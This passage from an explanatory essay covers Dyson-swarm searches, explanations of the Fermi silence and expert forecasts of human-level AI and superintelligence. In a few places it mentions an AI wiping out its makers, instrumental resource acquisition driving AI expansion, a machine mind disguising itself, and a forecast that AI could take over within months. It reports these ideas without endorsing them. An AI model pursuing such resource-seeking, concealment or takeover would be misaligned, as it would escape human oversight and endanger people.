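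Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, addressed the dust problem by modelling each galaxy's stars, dust and black hole together, using its brightness at 24 wavelengths. They checked what the method could detect by adding artificial signals of Dyson swarms to the data in 1,419 tests. It could detect a civilisation using 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in old galaxies with little dust, but only one using about 20 per cent in spirals like the Milky Way. None of the 129 real galaxies they studied showed evidence of a swarm, but the sample was so small that they could conclude only that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies contain swarms that capture a quarter of the starlight.

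The galaxy M77 shows how easily such a search can go wrong. It has a bright, dusty centre around a black hole, and in the model a swarm absorbed 18 per cent of its starlight. When Curtis and colleagues left out the centre, the estimate fell to 10 per cent, with a range of uncertainty that extended almost to zero. A civilisation that had filled the galaxy should produce heat wherever there are stars, not mainly in the middle.

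Other methods cover some of the gaps. Curtis and colleagues cite a 2016 search by Brian Lacki that ruled out completely enclosed, extremely cold galaxies among about three million. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes from radio surveys that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies produces artificial radio signals on a galactic scale. Together, the searches are good evidence that few galaxies, if any, have civilisations that use most of their starlight.

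Searches for galaxy-spanning civilisations reveal much less about smaller ones. Curtis and colleagues roughly estimate that an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy next to ours, would miss a complete Dyson swarm around the Sun. Humans would have to enclose the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light-years before the method could confidently detect them. A civilisation partway through its expansion could therefore escape notice, but only briefly. Crossing a galaxy takes at most about 100 million years, even at a thousandth of the speed of light, so nearly every galaxy should be either untouched or fully settled.

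### Seven candidate stars

Astronomers can detect smaller projects around stars closer to Earth. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos – II*, searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years. They compared the stars' brightness with 220,745 models of partial Dyson swarms, then discarded young stars, stars in dusty clouds and blurred images. Seven candidates remained, labelled A to G. All were red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars, and their extra infrared would match a swarm that captured about 7 to 17 per cent of their light.

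Background galaxies now explain most of Project Hephaistos's Dyson sphere candidates. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to A, B and G. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) used sharper radio images to show that the source near G was a distant galaxy with an active black hole. *Project Hephaistos – IV* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) used James Webb Space Telescope observations of D and E to identify a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star. WISE blurs together everything within 6 to 12 arcseconds, so it had combined each pair into one object.

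*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) reports strong signs of background galaxies near B and C and suggestive signs near A. The Webb telescope found galaxies near D and E, which leaves only F without an explanation. But the archival study found no obvious contamination near D or E, so its failure to find any near F is weak evidence that none is there. *Project Hephaistos – III* (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the candidate stars look like ordinary red dwarfs. It also adds three weaker candidates, two of which already show marginal signs of contamination.

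The original team had expected background galaxies to affect only a few candidates. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million have a suitable galaxy close behind them, which gives two or three cases among the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longest wavelengths. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy added to their light, so the rate among them could be higher. Among all five million stars, the estimated rate gives 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues consider 60 unrealistic too, because other steps in the search would have removed many of these cases, but it shows how a rare coincidence can produce seven candidates in so large a sample.

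An earlier paper from the project examined more than 100 million stars and estimated that, in the most favourable case, at most one in 100,000 had a partial Dyson swarm. The 2024 search considered only swarms that capture at least a tenth of a star's light and have temperatures between 100 and 700 kelvin. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on how astronomers might detect enormous machine minds, notes that compact designs would be hotter, though they let signals travel quickly between their parts. It adds that a mind might disguise itself as a natural object.

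Slow growth would also be hard to see. Balbi and Lingam cite a scenario in which AI systems from Earth expand into space at 1 per cent a year. After a thousand years, energy use would be about 21,000 times today's level, but only a billionth of the Sun's output.

### How much the silence should change anyone's mind

Whether the failure to find expanding civilisations is evidence against expansion depends on how common civilisations are. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, astronomers search 100,000 galaxies and find nothing. The four hypotheses are that civilisations are either common or rare and either usually expand or do not, and all four start out equally likely. If civilisations are common and usually expand, the search would miss them all only if their waste heat were unrecognisable, which has a 1 per cent chance. If civilisations are rare, at one per ten million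 galaxies, there is a 99 per cent chance that the sample contains none.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of finding nothing | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, usually expand | 25% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Common, never expand | 25% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Rare, usually expand | 25% | 99% | 33.0% |
| Rare, never expand | 25% | 100% | 33.3% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, scaled to add up to 100 per cent. Silence almost eliminates the first hypothesis and leaves "rare and expanding" about as likely as each of the remaining two. The probability that civilisations usually expand falls from 50 to 33 per cent.

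Someone who starts out 90 per cent sure that civilisations are common should react much more strongly. If they start with the same even odds that civilisations usually expand, the silence lowers that probability to 10 per cent. For someone who is 90 per cent sure that civilisations are rare, it falls only to 47 per cent. The silence is therefore strong evidence against premise 6 only for people who already have good reason to think that civilisations are common.

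### Civilisations may simply be rare

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that nobody has good reason to be confident that other civilisations exist. Researchers often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying together a best guess for each step, such as the share of planets on which life begins. This hides how little anyone knows about some of the steps. Once the calculation includes the full uncertainty, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe.

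The expected number of civilisations can be large even if there is a good chance that none exist. As a simplified example, suppose the Milky Way has ten billion suitable planets, and that the chance of a civilisation arising on each could be anything from 1 to 10⁻²⁰, with every power of ten equally likely. The average across this range is about 200 million civilisations, which makes the lack of any sign of them look very surprising, but there is also a 49 per cent chance that the galaxy has none. The average is high almost entirely because of the few cases in which civilisations arise very easily.

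This is the simplest explanation of the silence, since it needs no assumption about what aliens want. It also isn't evidence against a future expansion from Earth, because we would already have passed the difficult steps. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord therefore reject pessimism about humanity's survival based on the Fermi question. They haven't shown that life is rare, though. If astronomers found that life had started independently on several nearby planets, the low end of the range would become much less plausible and the silence would need another explanation.

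### Civilisations may expand too fast to see

Robin Hanson and three colleagues proposed in 2021 that fast-expanding civilisations exist but that their light has not yet reached us. In their model, advanced life requires several very unlikely steps in sequence. If there are n such steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time t grows in proportion to tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Civilisations would therefore have been extremely rare in the past and would now be appearing more and more often.

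The model's second main assumption is that some expanding civilisations spread at more than half the speed of light. Suppose one starts a billion light-years away. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light reaches us after a billion years. Its probes arrive a billion years later if they travel at half the speed of light, but only ten million years later at 99 per cent. Observers have little time to see such a fast civilisation coming, and once it arrives, no new civilisation is likely to evolve there. At a tenth of the speed of light, they would have nine billion years' warning and should see large expanding regions in the sky. So if expanding civilisations are at all common, the fact that we see none is evidence that they expand fast.

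Hanson's main evidence is that humanity seems to have appeared early. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, and the hard-steps formula implies that most civilisations should arise around them in the distant future. If expanding civilisations soon fill the universe, they will prevent later ones from arising, and our early date is no longer surprising. This argument is much weaker if planets around small stars are uninhabitable, since humanity would not be especially early. Hanson also assumes that some civilisations expand, so his model's success in explaining the silence is not evidence for premise 6.

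### Civilisations may stop growing or destroy themselves

Haqq-Misra and Baum conclude instead that exponential growth may not be sustainable for any intelligent civilisation. If so, civilisations that attempted it would collapse before they filled the galaxy, and those that survived would grow slowly or not at all. But limits on exponential growth don't necessarily stop expansion, because a civilisation that expands at a steady speed could still cross the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age.

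Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett reached a similar conclusion in 2022 from research on cities, whose economic output rises more than proportionally with their population. Such growth would become infinite in a finite time (a singularity) unless innovations kept resetting it, and each innovation has to come sooner than the last. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a planet-wide civilisation eventually can't keep up, and then either "burns out" or sees the danger and puts stability ahead of growth. But the human population's hyperbolic growth ended without a collapse or a collective decision to stop.

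*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) offers "mundanity" as an explanation and expresses doubt that anyone could control a galaxy's energy, except perhaps by building Dyson spheres around most of its stars. Self-replicating machines would build those spheres if they worked, so this amounts to a doubt about premise 5.

Any explanation in which civilisations arise but fail to expand has to apply to almost all of them. As Sandberg, Drexler and Ord point out, it would not be enough for 99 per cent of civilisations to destroy themselves. A galaxy that had produced a thousand would still have ten left. AI is a particularly poor explanation, because a superintelligence that wiped out its makers could still expand, unless it then stopped working or stayed where it was.

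### Would a superintelligence want to expand?

The best-known argument for premise 6 is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it. An AI system could therefore have a reason to expand even if expansion was not itself one of its goals. More computers could help a system whose goal was to prove theorems, and more defences could help one whose only goal was to protect a single city.

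This argument gives an agent a stronger reason to build a Dyson swarm than to settle other galaxies. Results from a computer 1,000 light-years away take 1,000 years to return, so distant resources are of little use to an agent that has a deadline or cares only about its own neighbourhood. They are valuable to an agent that wants as much of something as possible, wherever it is. Distant colonies could also change over time and become rivals, and developers might build AI systems that have limited tasks and stop when told to. But Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the launches would take little of a Dyson swarm's energy, so even a slight preference for expansion could be enough to motivate them.

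A second argument is that expansion needs only one agent to leave, even if most stay at home. Suppose a civilisation contains 1,000 groups able to launch probes, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one launches is 99.996 per cent. In Oxford University's article, Armstrong suggests that an oppressed or ideologically committed group might want to leave. A central government might then expand first to stop such groups from claiming the territory. Armstrong calls this perhaps the best reason for expansion.

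The assumption that agents choose independently is weak. If one government or AI system controls the Dyson swarm that powers the launches, its choice may be the only one that matters, and the chance could be 1 per cent after all. But a ban on launches would have to last. If the chance that someone evades it is one in a million each year, the chance that someone does so within a million years is 63 per cent.

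The stronger this second argument is, the less plausible it is that civilisations are common and able to expand but have all chosen not to. Anyone who accepts it should infer from the apparent absence of expanding civilisations either that civilisations are extremely rare or that interstellar expansion is much harder than the engineering studies suggest. Rarity would leave Kurzweil's forecast intact, but if expansion is that hard, premise 5 would be undermined.

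## What experts forecast and how much their judgement shows

Experts have made many forecasts of human-level AI but fewer of what would follow it. Their dates range from 2027 to the second half of the century, partly because they are answering different questions.

### Surveys about human-level AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents, 15 per cent of those contacted, had recently published at six leading venues. They were asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", based on what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and an even chance by 2047. Researchers in the 2022 survey had put the even chance at 2060, so the date moved 13 years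 closer in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

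The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' forecasts therefore imply about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, half of the 80 per cent chance by 2100. The same rough method gives about a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and even odds in the late 2050s.

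*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI is much earlier than most surveyed experts expect. However, the typical expert date has stayed roughly the same for over a decade, so the expected wait has become shorter.

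### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues deliberately asked the same question in several ways. Half of the respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The rest gave the chance by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The survey also asked when every occupation, rather than every task, would be automated.

| Question in 2023 | Years until an even chance |
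|---|---|
| All tasks, naming the year for a given chance | 17 |
| All tasks, giving the chance by a given year | 34 |
| All tasks, both versions combined | 24 |
| All occupations, both versions combined | 93 |

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is hard to justify, because a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain it. Respondents who answered about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have made full automation seem further away. In addition, only respondents who answered about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption.

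These differences matter more than the usual margin of error. A larger sample gives a more precise average of how researchers answer one wording, but doesn't show which wording brings out their real beliefs. The LEAP experts gave a slightly later date for AGI than the 2023 respondents, even though their definition is easier to satisfy, since it leaves out physical work and allows higher costs, and they answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress.

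A careless summary can change what forecasts appear to show. The panel's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, originally stated that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030. But the institute had asked what share of panellists would choose that scenario as the best description of events. A forecaster could be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23 per cent of the panel will call it rapid. That forecaster would answer 23 per cent but see no chance that most of the panel will call it rapid. The institute corrected the post after a reader objected.

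### Who answers

A survey can also mislead if people with strong views are more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues paid participants, revealed little about the subject in advance and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. That small share makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated the sample, but it means most answers came from people who had not thought about the question in depth.

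The experts' knowledge of AI did not make them reliable forecasters. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. Three years after that forecast, AI systems had proved famous conjectures.

Smaller surveys can have a very different mix of people. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the researcher emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. The most self-selected respondents are volunteers in open forecasting surveys. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes one such survey, in which the median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. The volunteers' predictions of 2025 benchmark scores had been about right, so their early date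 deserves some weight, but people who follow a group known for predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon are likely to share its views.

### Will current methods be enough?

Academic researchers are more sceptical about the methods behind recent progress. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its community for its March 2025 report. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

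This is a serious objection to the view that more computing is enough, but it isn't a forecast that AGI is far away, because a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect someone to find the missing method within five years. Kurzweil himself expects new methods to replace old ones. The question also leaves open what counts as a current approach. The first reasoning models appeared while the panel was working on its report, and a respondent could have regarded them as either larger language models or something new.

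The respondents were not typical of the people building the largest models. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people answered the survey. Of these, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about 20 per cent were students. They chose which topics to answer questions about, with just over 55 per cent choosing reasoning and 31 per cent choosing robots and other AI with a body. Researchers outside AI companies have less reason to promote those companies' products, but they see less of the companies' unreleased work.

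### Expectations of an intelligence explosion

Someone can expect human-level AI by 2047 without expecting it to improve itself rapidly. Grace and colleagues asked separately about an argument that AI systems that do nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave about an even chance that the argument was broadly correct.

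Respondents were more cautious about what would follow human-level AI. Their median estimate of the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically was 20 per cent within two years of human-level AI and 80 per cent within 30 years. For the arrival of AI vastly better than people at all professions, the estimates were 10 and 60 per cent. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical researcher did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

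The answers fit a slower route to superintelligence better than a sudden one. If human-level AI has an even chance of arriving by 2047, and vastly superhuman AI has a 60 per cent chance of following within 30 years, the chance of both by 2077 is about 30 per cent. This is a rough lower estimate, because it ignores cases in which human-level AI arrives after 2047 and vastly superhuman AI follows quickly. It also combines medians from different questions, so it may not match any one person's view.

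The medians had hardly changed since 2016, although language models had grown from a curiosity into a major industry. Respondents may have had a stable view of how research feeds back on itself, or chosen round numbers because they had little evidence to go on.

### Explosive growth and expansion into space

Faster technological progress does not necessarily bring explosive economic growth. LEAP's question about AI's overall importance is only slightly closer to a question about growth. Panellists compared AI in 2040 with earlier technologies on a ten-level scale. Experts gave a 35 per cent chance to level 8, which includes electricity, 24 per cent to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11 per cent to level 10, on a par with the rise of humans.

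Electricity transformed industry without raising economic growth to anything like 20 or 30 per cent a year, so a panellist who chooses level 8 can believe that AI will be enormously important and still reject an economic explosion. The 35 per cent for the top two levels is not a forecast of explosive growth either, because those levels don't specify a growth rate, and agriculture took thousands of years to change the world.

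Economic growth forecasts that give figures range from Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 per cent a year to Erdil and Besiroglu's roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100. These two forecasts cover different periods, so both could be right. They come from a few people who have published arguments, so they don't show how common either view is among economists.

None of the survey results described here concerns expansion beyond the solar system. AI researchers would have no special knowledge of interstellar dust or fusion rockets, and Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore adoption, which excludes the motives that premise 6 depends on. Expert opinion about AI therefore does not directly support the last two premises of Kurzweil's forecast, even if every respondent expects superintelligence.

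### The revisions of November 2026

Several groups that specialise in forecasting AI now expect superhuman AI much sooner than the surveyed experts do. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

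| Forecasters | Time of forecast | What they forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | better and cheaper at every task | even chance by 2047 |
| Open survey volunteers | 2025 | better at every cognitive task | median 2030 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
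| Sentinel | November 2026 | superhuman AI | about 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts later and then earlier. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By then Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had pushed back the date by which he saw an even chance of fully automated programming to late 2029. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought that date forward to mid-2028.

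In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident. The move to 2027 followed less than three months later. Dates that moved so far in three months must still be very uncertain, although frequent revision is good practice when the evidence changes, and the group publishes its reasons.

The LEAP panel finished its survey before this news, and its members may since have changed their minds too, though they had been slow to do so in the past. Over the nine months to May 2026, 74 per cent of the panellists who answered both times moved their estimate of AI's importance by no more than one level. The panel expected the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success to grow from 1.5 hours on 20 April to about 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR reported a model with a time horizon of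 3.1 hours.

### The case for slower change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are among the best-known experts who forecast slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products that use them, and people adopting those products. Organisations have to rearrange work, learn where the systems fail and satisfy regulators, and better models don't speed up all of these steps.

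This disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same capability trends. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to ignore adoption, but Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption will determine the pace of change. Their argument is convincing for hospitals and power grids, where mistakes are dangerous and change is slow, but less so for AI research inside an AI company, which can adopt its own systems immediately. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin while most of the economy still looked normal, though turning it into rapid industrial growth would involve many of the delays they describe.

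### When forecasters share their evidence

The agreement among the November forecasts is less impressive because the forecasters had all just seen the same news and so did not reach it independently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many people revising their dates in response to METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic. He discusses, among others, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain.

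The AI Futures Project checked its forecast with several methods, but these overlap too. One extends the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement and gives July or September 2027. Another extends the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated and gives late 2027. Another extends researchers' reports of how much AI helps them and gives mid-2028. Much of the evidence behind these methods concerns a single company. If Anthropic's progress is unusual, or METR has overestimated its speed, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

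A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ. The average of their forecasts is then as reliable as the average of

1 ÷ (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

independent forecasters. If ρ is zero, a thousand forecasters count as a thousand. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about two. Nobody has measured ρ for forecasts of superintelligence, but people who read the same reports and discuss them with one another are unlikely to have a value near zero.

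Broad surveys may have the same problem in a milder form. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they entered it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gives a median of 19 years to human level, close to the 24 years from the direct question about all tasks. Many respondents may have reached their dates this way. If so, their agreement would add no evidence beyond the trends themselves.
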